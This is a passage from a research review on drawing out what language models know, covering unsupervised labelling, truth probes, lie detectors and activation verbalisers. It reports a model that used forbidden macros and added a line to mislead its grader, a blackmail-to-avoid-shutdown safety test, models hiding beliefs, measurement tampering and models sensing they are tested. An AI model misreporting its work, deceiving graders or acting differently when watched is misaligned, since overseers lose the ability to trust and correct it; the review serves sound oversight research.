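| Lying and cheating are more harmless | 0.6 | 0 | −2.0 |
| Honesty and cheating are more harmless | 0.3 | 0 | −4.8 |
| All four | 0.95 | 4 | −4.2 |

(The formula counts each clashing pair twice, once in each order.) Labelling everything "true" makes the labels very easy to guess, and only the penalty for contradictions rules this out. But the second row is as free of contradictions as the first, and it scores lower only because it is less natural to a model trained on what people write about lying and cheating.

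There are too many possible sets of labels to try them all, so the search starts with about eight random labels. It then repeatedly picks an example, gives it the label that the model rates most probable given the other labels, fixes any contradictions, and keeps the change if the score rises. Early on, it also accepts some changes that lower the score, to avoid getting stuck. The researchers then train the model on the final labels.

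| Task | Trained on its own labels | Trained on outside labels |
|---|---|---|
| Is this solution to a school mathematics problem right? | 77.0% | 78.1% (correct labels) |
| Is this answer true or a common misconception? | 90.9% | 92.0% (correct labels) |
| Which reply is more helpful and harmless? | 68.0% | 65.5% (one person's choices) |
| Which of two blog posts did a man write? | 79.7% | 80.5% (correct labels) |

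Five people who tried the blog task got only 60% right, so the method brought out an ability that the human judges did not have. In a larger test, the team trained one assistant with a reward model built from the method's labels and another with a reward model built from high-quality human labels. The two did equally well on average, but the assistant trained without human labels scored higher on chat and safety and lower on mathematics and programming. The scores came from another reward model, so they are also a proxy.

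The team also built a task that the method could not do, based on an imagined person who prefers any poem that mentions the sun. They asked the model only which poem was better, and it did no better than guessing. The search finds a distinction that the model already draws readily, and nothing in the poems revealed this person's taste. So a developer who wants a model to share one researcher's taste, as Gu and colleagues did, still has to ask that researcher.

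*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) offers a theory of why such methods work. It treats them as searches for the set of answers that is jointly most probable under the pretrained model, and argues that this model is the best available guide because it has learned from the most data. The theory also implies a risk: if a false idea is more probable than the truth under the pretrained model, the most coherent set of answers will be false.

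Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, set out to produce this failure. They took pairs of solutions to mathematics problems, one right and one wrong, and added a remark that a character agreed with one of the two, chosen at random. This lowered most methods' accuracy by more than 10 percentage points. Adding extra punctuation instead lowered it by less than five points for most methods, and changing the tense by less than two. They also gave the methods politicians' statements and asked which were factually correct. Almost every method sorted the statements by political leaning instead, which the models evidently distinguished more readily than truth.

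Two further tests imitated other conditions of real use. In one, the methods had to pick out malicious computer commands after seeing a collection in which at least 99% were harmless, as most real commands are. Nearly all did poorly, except for a small classifier that had learned to tell true statements from false ones on simple comparisons of numbers. It ranked a malicious command as more suspicious than a harmless one 87% of the time, but only 67% with a smaller language model. In the other test, the team mixed mathematics problems with political value judgements that have no correct answer. The methods were about as confident about the value judgements as about the mathematics.

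Canavan and colleagues tried combining several methods, and also tried adding easy labelled examples to the search for consistency. Each helped sometimes, but not reliably. They used a substitute for Wen's full method that needs less compute and had produced labels of similar accuracy in earlier work, and they did not train the models on the results. The full method might do somewhat better, but it has no obvious protection against a false but coherent idea, since its score measures how coherent the labels are.

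### Telling the model who is judging

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* proposes training the model on flawed feedback and telling it what the flaws are. Each training example includes a description of the evaluator who rewarded it. After training, the developers describe an ideal evaluator to the model and hope it will produce what that evaluator would reward.

In the first experiment, the researchers trained a small model on political writing, with descriptions declaring one of four viewpoints: strongly progressive, moderately progressive, moderately conservative or strongly conservative. They then asked it to write for an unbiased evaluator, and another model judged whether its answers to opposite requests were even-handed. The trained model's answers were even-handed in 64.8% of cases, compared with 49.8% after the same training without descriptions and 49.4% with randomly shuffled descriptions.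 The original model had scored 82.0%, so the descriptions roughly halved the drop caused by the biased material.

The second experiment concerned flattery. A user offers an answer to a sum such as 4 + 3, and the model must say whether it is correct. The reward depends on how suggestible the evaluator is, a number s that the prompt states as a percentage:

| | Model says "correct" | Model says "incorrect" |
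|---|---|---|
| The user's answer is right | 1 or s, whichever is larger | 0 |
| The user's answer is wrong | s | 1 |

Training used values of s from 0.5 to 1.5. When the researchers then described an evaluator with s = 0, who could not be flattered, the model approved 21.6% of wrong answers, compared with 47.9% after training without descriptions. The 21.6% is an average over nine training runs, and the model learned to use the description in six of them.

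Neither experiment tests the hardest part of the idea. As the table shows, telling the truth already earned the highest reward whenever s was below 1, which was half of the training range. The model only had to keep doing what the less suggestible evaluators had rewarded. Similarly, an unbiased writer's position lies somewhere between the four political viewpoints. The owner of Christiano's vault would need the model to go beyond the best evaluator it had encountered. The researchers also chose which version of the flattery model to keep by testing it at s = 0.25, a value they had otherwise held back, and they could do this because they knew the correct answers to the sums.

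They acknowledge that a real description of the evaluator will contain mistakes, and that a model may not take a hypothetical evaluator seriously. They reply that describing how one gives feedback is easier than giving perfect feedback. That is plausible for a known political slant, but much less so for influences that people do not notice in themselves. Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers, for example, denied that the position of the stockings had affected their choice, and would have written a false description in good faith.

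### Arguments and critiques

Developers can also try to help people evaluate a model's work. In a debate, two copies of a model argue for different answers and a person decides which has the better case. In a simpler version, one model critiques another's work, so a reader who would not have found the flaw in a long program only has to confirm it. Both methods depend on a point being easier to check than to discover.

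*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* lists debate among the methods that have matched training on correct labels. Critiques did less well in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, where the strong model learned to write them for the weak teacher. Two researchers tuned this and other methods by hand, and none recovered more than 23% of the gap on chat preferences. The teacher was a very small model, and a person would probably benefit more from a good critique.

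Christiano has objected that some of what a model knows would never come out in such a debate. For example, a network that can predict how proteins fold but not explain why would have no reasons to give a judge. Heimer Carlson was in that position before anyone asked him to circle the part of the picture that mattered. He could have correctly told a doubter that a chick was male, but he would have lost the debate to anyone with a plausible argument that it was female.

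### When the answer key is wrong

All these experiments assume that somebody has the correct answers. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) shows that this assumption has become fragile. It collected 50 unpublished problems from specialists in theoretical physics, each of which would typically take a leading expert up to a day. Every answer was a number or a short list of numbers that was hard to guess, so a program could mark it. GPT-6 Astra, using web search and its own computer programs, got 49 right.

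Astra's score was lower at first because the team had marked several more of its answers wrong. When they went back to the specialists who had supplied the problems, they found that the specialists' solutions contained subtle errors and that Astra had been right in every case.

Chandra and colleagues do not say how many of the 50 official answers were wrong, but suppose it was four. Astra would have scored 45. A model that was no better at physics but could predict the specialists' mistakes would have scored 49. Training on that answer key would have rewarded the second model, as one would expect from Friedl and colleagues' theorem about learnable mistakes.

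The errors were found because the model and the answer key disagreed, somebody took the disagreement seriously, and specialists could settle it by redoing the calculation. If both had made the same mistake, there would have been no disagreement to investigate. Much of physics also can't be checked by redoing a calculation. For example, there is no answer key for which problems are interesting, and Chandra and colleagues have the impression, which they could not quantify, that AI agents do not share physicists' sense of this.

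The researchers in these experiments also used the correct answers for more than final scoring. Burns and colleagues consulted them many times while developing their methods, although they held out GPT-4 and about half of the language tasks. Canavan and colleagues needed them to decide which end of some classifiers' scales meant "true". A developer without correct answers would have to choose among methods some other way, perhaps by picking the one with the most convincing results, which would favour a model that tells people what they already believe.

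The choice of tasks may also make the methods look better than they are. Researchers can score a model only on questions that people have already answered, and the model has usually read a lot of what people wrote about them. Knowledge that a model has discovered for itself may be harder to draw out. Canavan and colleagues point out that if a method failed on such knowledge, the failure could stay hidden until it caused serious harm. Their example is a system that monitors other AI systems for crimes too subtle for people to notice.

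In a more realistic test, called sandwiching, non-experts supervise the model and experts mark the results. The supervision then contains real human mistakes instead of a small model's. But the test needs experts who know more than the supervisors, so it can't cover questions on which the model is more capable than every expert.

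## Can what a model takes to be true be read from its activations?

When nobody can check a model's answers, developers can still record its activations as it processes statements and train a *probe*, a small classifier, to predict from the activations whether each statement is true. The reporter in Christiano's vault example was also meant to work from activations, but it had to answer any question in words, while a probe answers a single yes-or-no question.

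*Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) traces the method to Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio, who used the activations of image-recognition networks to predict what a picture showed. In 2023 Azaria and Mitchell used it to predict from a language model's activations whether a statement was true.

### A probe with two inputs

A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results, plus a constant:

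score = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + b

Real probes read thousands of activations, but two are enough to show the idea. Suppose they take these values after a model reads four statements:

| Statement | a₁ | a₂ | Score with weights 2 and −2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Two plus two is four | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Paris is in Spain | 2 | 3 | −2 |
| Two plus two is five | 0 | 1 | −2 |

The activation a₁ is larger than a₂ for both true statements and smaller for both false ones, so the difference between them separates the two groups, though neither activation does so by itself. The formula 1 / (1 + e^(−score)) turns the score into a probability, and a score of 2 becomes 88%.

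To find the weights, a computer minimises the sum, over many labelled statements, of

ln(1 + e^(−y · score))

where y is 1 for one class and −1 for the other. As in training a reward model, a confident mistake adds much more to the sum than a confident correct answer. *Telling FIBS* (2026) fits its probes for falsehoods with this formula and leaves the language model itself unchanged. A cruder method subtracts the average activations of the false statements, here (1, 2), from those of the true ones, (2, 1). This gives weights of 1 and −1, which draw the same dividing line.

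A probe can do very well on such statements without detecting whether they are true. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) trained probes on simple factual statements and tested them on similar statements containing "not". The probes for layers 4 to 10 were almost perfect on the plain statements, but on the negated ones their AUC (the chance of ranking a random true statement above a random false one) was near 0. This could happen if the probes detected whether "Paris" and "France" belong together, since they would then classify "Paris is not in France" as true. Probes for the middle layers handled negation correctly.

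### Finding truth without labels

A probe of this kind needs labels from someone who knows the answers. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) tried to do without these labels in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*. Their method, *Contrast-Consistent Search*, relies on the fact that exactly one of "yes" and "no" is the correct answer to a yes-or-no question.

Each question appears twice, once with each answer: "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". Exactly one of the two is right. If p⁺ is the probability that the "Yes" version is true and p⁻ the probability that the "No" version is, the two should therefore add up to one. The first term of the loss penalises any departure from this:

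consistency = (p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))²

A probe could satisfy this term by answering 0.5 every time. The second term rules that out by asking for at least one of the probabilities to be near zero:

confidence = min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The search is for the probe weights that minimise the sum of the two terms, averaged over all the questions.

| p⁺ | p⁻ | Consistency | Confidence | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
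| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.49 | 0.64 | 1.13 |

A probe could get a perfect loss just by detecting whether the text ended in "Yes" or "No". To prevent this, before the search starts, the researchers subtract the average activations of all the "Yes" versions from the activations of each "Yes" version, and do the same for the "No" versions.

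Another difficulty is that swapping the probabilities leaves the loss unchanged, as the first two rows of the table show. The search therefore sorts the questions into two groups without showing which group means "yes". Burns and colleagues suggested a way to settle this without labels, but in their tests they used whichever reading was more accurate, which requires knowing the correct answers.

Averaged over five models and ten sets of questions, the method got 71.2% of answers right. Asking the models directly got 67.2%, after correcting for any bias towards one answer, and a probe trained on correct labels got 83.7%. In a further test, closer to the method's purpose, the researchers put a series of wrongly answered questions before each new one to get the models to continue the pattern. The accuracy of UnifiedQA's direct answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the answers read from its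 activations stayed accurate (82.1% before, 83.8% after). Most of the other models were not misled, so this evidence comes mainly from one model.

### Truth is not the only thing that comes in opposites

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that any way of sorting questions into two groups can satisfy this loss perfectly. For example, let h be 1 for questions with an even number of letters and 0 for the rest. A probe with p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h has

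consistency = (h − (1 − (1 − h)))² = 0

confidence = min(h, 1 − h)² = 0

No truth probe could do better. Their second theorem starts from any probe, however imperfect, and replaces both probabilities by one minus their value on whichever questions one likes. The answers to those questions flip and the loss stays the same. (This holds for a symmetrical version of the loss, which the team used to correct a bias in the original.)

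The theorems show only that such probes exist. A linear probe may be unable to count letters from activations, and even where an irrelevant solution is possible, the search may never find it. The result depends on which distinction stands out most in the activations, so Farquhar and colleagues ran experiments to see what the search finds in practice.

They began with film reviews, which the probes were supposed to sort into positive and negative, and added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. Accuracy on the reviews dropped to 50%, no better than guessing. A substantial number of the Contrast-Consistent Search probes sorted the prompts perfectly by the random word instead, and two simpler methods that also use no labels gave similar results.

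Real data is unlikely to end in "Banana" or "Shed", but it may well contain opinions. When the prompt included a remark that Alice thought the review was positive or negative, the probes predicted Alice's opinion rather than the review's sentiment. Farquhar and colleagues add that the probes may have been detecting whether her opinion matched the proposed answer, rather than the opinion itself.

In a subtler version, Alice gave no opinion on the text. The prompt only showed her sorting earlier texts by topic. She sorted them correctly unless the topic was a company, because she disliked capitalism. Almost half of the Contrast-Consistent Search probes gave the wrong answer she would have given about companies and the right answer about everything else. They differed from the other half only in their random starting weights, and a developer without an answer key would have had no obvious reason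 to prefer either half.

*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) explains part of the problem. Subtracting the averages removes the most prominent difference within a pair, which is the wording, but the next most prominent difference may not be truth.

Adding more rules of logic would probably rule out the banana and shed features, but it might not isolate truth. Farquhar and colleagues expect capable models to represent what other people believe, and a sensible person's beliefs are also logically consistent. Burns hoped that a model would contain only a handful of such truth-like features, few enough to list and examine. Farquhar and colleagues think there would be many, because representing the views of political groups, superstitious people and celebrities helps a model predict internet text. I found no experiment that settles how many there are, so Burns could still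 be right, but the Alice results are a reason not to rely on it.

### Models that answer wrongly on purpose

To find out whether a probe tracks the truth or the model's output, researchers need a model whose outputs are false in a known way. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) made 96 such models by training eight language models on each of 12 tasks. A quirky model answers correctly when the prompt mentions Alice and makes systematic errors when it mentions Bob. In the addition task, for instance, Bob accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high.

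The team trained probes on prompts with Alice and tested them on prompts with Bob. With Alice, the correct answer and the model's answer are the same, so a probe for either one would fit the training data, much as both the direct translator and the human simulator fit the vault's labels. With Bob, probes on the middle layers mostly still gave the correct answer, while probes on later layers sometimes followed the model's output. The team therefore chose a layer without looking at Bob's results, taking the earliest one whose probe had at least 95% of the best probe's advantage over guessing on the training task.

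The best method, a labelled probe that reads both halves of a contrast pair, recovered 89% of the gap between untruthful and truthful performance. In a harder test, Mallen and colleagues trained probes on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested them on the hardest quarter of Bob's. The best probe reached an AUC of 0.79. A probe trained to give Bob's answers had 0.53, and one trained on correct answers to Alice's questions had 0.87, so the share of the gap recovered was

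(0.79 − 0.53) / (0.87 − 0.53) ≈ 3/4

Contrast-Consistent Search recovered 54% when it used only Alice's easy questions and 15% when it used all the questions. Its main appeal had been that it could learn from unlabelled questions, but adding them here made it worse.

These results are encouraging, and the design is sound because the correct answer is known and differs from the output. But the same training that taught each model Bob's errors also taught it Alice's correct answers, which favoured keeping both available. A model trained only on people's mistakes might not represent the right answer. The best method's recovery also fell from 76% to 69% when the team adjusted all of a model's weights instead of a small add-on.

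Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*, built a version of the vault in Python. A list holds a diamond, and a robber and a protector each run a few commands. The program then measures how shiny the contents are, how hard they are, and whether the word "Diamond" appears when they are printed. In one case the robber takes the diamond, but a rock of the same hardness stays behind and the protector has rewritten the functions that report the shine and the contents, so all three measurements look fine.

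The model learns to predict the measurements, which the developers can trust only in simple cases where tampering never happens. They then have to rank cases with a real diamond above cases where all the measurements are fake. One method trains a probe to recognise botched tampering, which leaves the measurements contradicting each other, in the hope that successful tampering looks similar inside the model.

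Four methods beat the simple baselines on the diamond task. In another of the four datasets, an AI in a story has to reach a profit target and may forge the bank's website instead. The probe for botched tampering did best there but was far from perfect, and some probes trained only on trusted cases ranked the forgeries above the real profits. In the most realistic dataset, the task is to tell whether a program is correct or merely passes its tests, and none of the methods made much progress on it. The underlying model predicted the test results only moderately well (an AUC of 0.77), so it may not have had much knowledge to extract.

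### Harder tests for lie detectors

A lie detector that finds no lie in a model trained to make false statements could be right, because the model may have come to "believe" the statements or may have learned them as a reflex. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, looked at seven families of models that other researchers had used to test such detectors and found little evidence that most held the beliefs they were supposed to be hiding.

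The three researchers from the UK's AI Security Institute trained 13 models whose written reasoning shows what they are hiding. One assumes the user is a woman, and translates "I went to the bakery" into French with the feminine "je suis allée". When asked directly about the user's gender, it writes in its reasoning that it knows the gender and should deny knowing, then does so.

They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers cleared, for which guessing gives 0.5. When a prompt told ordinary models to lie, the typical score was 0.81–0.85. On the 13 trained models:

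| Detector | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| Two earlier methods, one a probe and the other based on answers to follow-up questions | 0.50 and 0.52 |
| New probe that reads activations after the question "Did you lie?" | 0.65 |
| A language model that reads the written reasoning | 0.82 |

The last result makes the method look better than it is, because Cooney and colleagues had selected models whose reasoning revealed their deception. They acknowledge the circularity, since proving that a model believes the opposite of what it says already requires some kind of lie detector. They also rechecked a well-known earlier result, in which a probe caught at least 96% of deceptive answers with 1% false alarms. After they corrected an error in how the released code set the threshold, the figure fell to 73.2%.

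Some probes that work well in one setting fail in another. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) tested a possible reason. They had three language models play characters such as a flat-earther and a medieval physician, and collected the false answers the models gave in character along with the true ones they gave as ordinary assistants. Most existing probes told the two apart. But every false answer came after a prompt that set up a character, so a probe could succeed just by detecting the prompt. The team then placed the true answers after the character's prompt as well.

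They also built a test that sets truth against obedience. The model has to work out 7 + 6 and put the answer in square brackets, and the probe has to rank "(13)", which is correct but breaks the instruction, above "[11]". These are the AUCs for Llama 3.3 70B:

| What the probe learned from | Separate prompts | Same prompt | Truth against obedience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple facts stated by an assistant | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.11 |
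| Orders to be honest or dishonest | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.17 |
| Cooney and colleagues' "Did you lie?" | 0.90 | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| Simple facts, plus orders to answer wrongly | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

The first three probes had evidently learned something closer to "the model is doing as it should" than to "this is true". The team's own probe, in the last row, was trained partly on cases where giving the correct answer meant disobeying an order, so its perfect score in the final column is unsurprising. Its 0.98 with the characters is better evidence, since it had not been trained on them. But on a newer model, Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe scored almost perfectly on all the tests for known confusions but only 0.17 with the characters. Something else must have caused the low score, and von Klinski and colleagues do not know what.

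A probe can fail even when the activations contain the truth. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) describes probes that fail because their training examples never distinguished the truth from the answer the model had been told to give. A linear probe could still recover the truth in these cases. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) found that a probe trained on every kind of truth and lie in its collection worked on all of them, while a probe trained on one unusual kind of lie tended to rank ordinary true statements below false ones (an AUC of about 0.28). Wider training data therefore helps, but it can't include a kind of deception that nobody has thought of.

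### Stable answers and sparse features

Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Correct Answers Have Stable Latent Knowledge Support?*, ask whether a model's correct answers rest on stable internal representations. They tested 16 models on 4,411 facts and mathematics problems, which they reworded, reformatted, translated or placed in a new context. After subtracting the shifts common to all items, such as the general effect of switching language, they measured how far the activations for each item moved.

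When the model Qwen2.5-7B had first answered a question correctly, it stayed correct under new wordings 83.8% of the time if its activations were steadier, and 66.3% of the time if they were less steady. The team measured steadiness and accuracy on different kinds of rewording, so this is a fair prediction. Copying activations in the last quarter of the layers from the original question into the reworded one restored the right answer 87% of the time, compared with 7% when the activations came from a different question of the same type.

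This is good evidence that stability predicts reliability. It is much weaker evidence about latent knowledge in the sense of the vault, because a model prepares its output in the late layers, and copying them may just copy the answer it was about to output. Shi and colleagues did not test whether the truth could be read while the model's output was false.

Park, Choi and colleagues (2026) claim in *MechELK* to recover hidden knowledge behind wrong answers with an average accuracy of 84.7%. They look for features that raise the probability of the correct answer, check that these features do so, and then strengthen them. The first two steps require the correct answer as an input, so a developer couldn't use the method on a question whose answer is unknown. Steering a model towards a known answer also doesn't reveal what the model knows. The reported figures are inconsistent too. The method's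 six results in the paper's main table average 83.4%, not 84.7%, and those for Contrast-Consistent Search average 74.0%, not the 78.5% given in the text.

The features in *MechELK* come from a *sparse autoencoder*. Networks tend to represent many more features than they have activations, so each activation takes part in several. A sparse autoencoder is a second, small network that rewrites the activations h as a long list of features f, most of them zero, and then reconstructs h from the list:

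f = ReLU(W₁h + b₁), h ≈ W₂f + b₂

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. In Park and colleagues' example, 4,096 activations become 65,536 possible features. Researchers hoped that each feature would correspond to one recognisable idea, perhaps including truth or deception, so that they could look up the feature instead of training a probe. The results on practical tasks in 2025 were disappointing. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) compared probes built on these features with ordinary methods across many classification tasks and found no consistent advantage. An ordinary probe can use any direction in the activations, but the autoencoder learns to reconstruct them, imperfectly, and its features may not include the distinction someone needs.

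### Information, use and belief

Even a very accurate probe shows only that the activations contain some information, which the model may never use. Researchers can test whether the model uses it by changing the activations along the probe's direction and seeing whether the output changes. Mallen and colleagues did this and found that the output changed far more with the crude probes, which are built from a difference between averages, than with the fitted ones, although both kinds could predict the truth.

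The labels cause a second problem, because a probe for truth and a probe for educated opinion would fit the same examples. The same problem made the human simulator hard to rule out. A probe also returns a number whether or not the model has a matching category, so one trained to detect "bad air" would return a score even for a model that represents only viruses.

It is therefore unclear when a probe has found something that deserves the name "belief". Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four requirements, each of which a representation can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

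- accuracy: it generally matches the facts where one would expect the model to know them;
- coherence: it treats logically related statements consistently;
- uniformity: it works the same way across different subjects;
- use: the model relies on it in producing its output.

Contrast-Consistent Search looked only for coherence, and a probe that tracked whether "banana" or "shed" had been added to the text met that standard too. The probes that labelled negated statements the wrong way round were accurate on plain statements but not coherent. Researchers test whether a probe is accurate more often than whether the model uses the information the probe finds, although use is what separates a belief from information that is only present in the activations.

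Murray Shanahan has argued that a bare language model doesn't really know anything, because all it does is predict sequences. Herrmann and Levinstein answer that this confuses what a system was trained for with how it succeeds. Evolution selected people for having descendants, and people still came to track the truth about many things because doing so helped them survive and reproduce. This answer seems right, but it shows only that a model could have beliefs. Experiments are needed to show whether a particular model does.

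Others think the exact meaning of "knowledge" or "belief" matters less than the practical purpose. Farquhar and colleagues are content to call "knowledge" whatever in the weights causes a model to predict successfully. Cooney and colleagues note that a detector may help an auditor even if it picks up general misbehaviour instead of lying. But they also describe a more ambitious use, in which a developer would claim with 95% confidence that a model does not believe it has some dangerous goal. That claim depends heavily on what counts as a belief.

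Role-play makes the question harder. A model playing a flat-earther may represent the character's views coherently and use them to produce its answers, so those views could meet two of the four requirements. Von Klinski and colleagues avoid the difficulty by defining a model's belief as what it consistently says as an ordinary assistant with no incentive to lie. They also discard every question the assistant gets wrong. This gives them clean labels, but it limits the test to things the model will say when asked. The test doesn't cover what the model won't say, which the owner of the vault needs to know.

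## Can internal activity be translated into plain language?

A probe answers only a question that someone chose in advance. An *activation verbaliser*, a language model trained to describe another model's activations in plain language, might also mention things that nobody thought to ask about. Researchers train verbalisers in two main ways. They train Activation Oracles on questions whose answers they already know. They train natural language autoencoders to describe an activation well enough for another model to rebuild it from the description, which requires no known answers.

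### Asking questions about activations

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained copies of language models to accept activations as part of a prompt. Suppose someone wants to know whether a target model has registered a film review as positive. They run the target on the review and save its activations at three words. They then give the oracle a prompt with three question marks as placeholders, followed by "Is this a positive sentiment?" At each placeholder they add one set of saved activations, v, to the oracle's own activations, h:

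new h = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖

Here h and v are long lists of numbers, and ‖h‖ is the length of h, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The scaling makes the added part as long as h. The oracle then runs the result through its remaining layers and answers in words.

The oracles learned from about a million examples of three types:

- questions about the target's instructions, such as what tone the assistant uses when its instructions are to act like a pirate;
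- yes-or-no questions from seven existing collections, such as whether a statement is true;
- requests for the words that came just before or after the saved activations.

The last type needs no labels, since any text supplies its own answers.

Karvonen and colleagues then tested the oracles on targets that had received extra training the oracles had not. For instance, they taught a target the tastes of 100 invented people, gave it only "My name is Maria Silva", and asked the oracle for her favourite food. On such questions, oracles for the open models were right about 14% of the time, compared with 5% for models without oracle training. The oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5, a small Anthropic model, reached 35%. Other targets hinted at a secret word without stating it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method of reading activations. These scores are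 low, but the correct answers were in neither the prompt nor the oracle's training data, so the oracles probably got some of them from the targets' activations.

The oracles are often wrong, and they answer even when they have little evidence, because they were not trained to express uncertainty. Like the reporter in Christiano's vault, they can learn only from questions that people can answer in some other way, which excludes tentative conclusions that a model never states in its output.

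### Rebuilding an activation from its description

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, do without an answer key. Their verbaliser receives the target's activations at one *token* (a word or piece of a word) and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens. A second model, the reconstructor, sees only the description and tries to rebuild the activations. If h is the original, z the description and R(z) the reconstruction, training tries to minimise

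loss = average of ‖h − R(z)‖²

The researchers report success as the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − loss / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

where h̄ is the average of all the activations. Suppose that guessing h̄ every time gives an average squared error of 0.50, and the reconstructions have an error of 0.15. The FVE is then 1 − 0.15/0.50 = 0.7. Perfect reconstruction would give 1.

Both models begin as copies of the target, but an untrained copy has never received activations in place of a word, so its descriptions are nonsense. In some early runs that started directly from these copies, reconstruction improved but the text ended up garbled. The team therefore added a warm start. Claude Opus 4.5 read passages cut off at random points and listed the features a language model would most likely use to predict what came next. The team trained the verbaliser to produce these summaries from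 the target's activations at the cut, and the reconstructor to predict those activations from the summaries. This brought the FVE to 0.3–0.4. Opus 4.5 never saw the activations, so its summaries were guesses about what they might contain.

After the warm start, each training step works as follows:

1. The target processes ordinary text, and the researchers save some of its activations.
2. The verbaliser describes them.
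3. The reconstructor rebuilds the activations from the descriptions.
4. Reinforcement learning makes descriptions that led to small errors more likely, while a penalty on KL divergence helps to keep the text readable.
5. Ordinary training adjusts the reconstructor to reduce its errors.

The finished autoencoders had an FVE of 0.6–0.8. This score is a proxy objective, because the reward does not depend on whether a description is true. The two models might also develop a hidden code, as with similar entries in the Alignment Research Center's contest. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for one by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points and translating them into French. Reconstruction became only slightly less accurate, so the reconstructor was not relying on exact wording or order. However, a code made of false statements would survive all three changes.

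### Editing a rhyme

If a description captures something the target uses, it should be possible to change what the target does by changing the description. The team tested this on Claude Opus 4.6 with a couplet whose first line ends "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model normally finishes with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The verbaliser's description of the activations at the line break already mentioned a rabbit, though the model had not yet written any of the second line.

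The researchers replaced "rabbit" with "mouse", "habit" with "house" and "carrots" with "cheese" throughout the description. They ran both versions through the reconstructor and took the difference:

Δ = R(edited description) − R(original description)

They then added this difference to the target's activations at the line break only, with α setting its strength:

new h = h + α‖h‖ · Δ / ‖Δ‖

When the edit was strong enough, the model stopped ending the line with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The edit worked only about half the time, and some results were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". Replacing the activations outright with the reconstruction of the edited description had no effect on Opus 4.6.

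The edited description contained the word "mouse", so the change may have made that word more likely without altering a plan. A second experiment avoided this problem. The user asked for a random odd number, but the model's instructions included a formula that rewarded even ones. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers then changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description of the activations at the end of the formula. The model gave odd numbers much more often than before, and more often than after a random change to the activations. The edit named no number, so this is better evidence that the description had picked up something the model was using. But the model's preference for even numbers varied with small details of the prompt and did not appear in the public version of the model.

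### What auditors found

Anthropic used the autoencoders to examine new models before release. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian or another language. In one Russian case, the autoencoders' descriptions mentioned Russian before the most obvious cue, the word "vodka", appeared in the message. The model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". The researchers examined five conversations, each with a switch to a different language. In all five, references to the eventual language appeared well before the switch, while references to other foreign languages stayed near zero.

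The model seemed fixated on the idea that the user's first language was not English. The researchers suspected that somebody had translated the questions in some training examples into English but left the answers in the original language. They searched the training data and found such examples. This is the best of the audit findings because the researchers used the descriptions only to form a suspicion, which they then confirmed in the training data.

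The auditors could also compare the descriptions with a second method in a case where Opus 4.6 ignored a calculator's result. The researchers had rigged the tool to return 492, but the model reported the correct answer, 491, without mentioning the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 before using the tool, and a separate analysis of which internal features influenced the answer supported this.

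Other findings are harder to confirm because they concern thoughts that a model never put into words. Claude Mythos Preview, another Anthropic model, received a task that forbade macros (short stored programs). It used one anyway and added a line to its code declaring that it had not. Its written output did not discuss this, but the descriptions of its internal activity mentioned a grader and referred to the line as a way to mislead the grader.

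In a safety test, Opus 4.6 learns that an engineer who plans to shut it down is having an affair, and the researchers watch whether it resorts to blackmail. In one run it declined and expressed no doubt that the situation was real. One of the descriptions read "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". To measure such suspicions more widely, the team sampled 50 tokens from each conversation and counted the conversation if a description of any of them referred to a test. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the rates were:

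| Conversations | Descriptions that referred to a test |
|---|---|
| Safety test of destructive actions while coding | 16% |
| SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems | 26% |
| Real use of Claude by people who had agreed to share their data | under 1% |

In the destructive-coding test, the model never said it suspected it was being tested. The method found suspicion at a rate above 5% in ten of the 16 tests, and in seven of those ten the model never voiced any. These rates are useful for comparing tests, but not for estimating how strongly the model suspects it is being tested. On the blackmail test, for instance, the method found fewer suspicions than the model openly expressed, because the 50 sampled tokens often missed the relevant passage.

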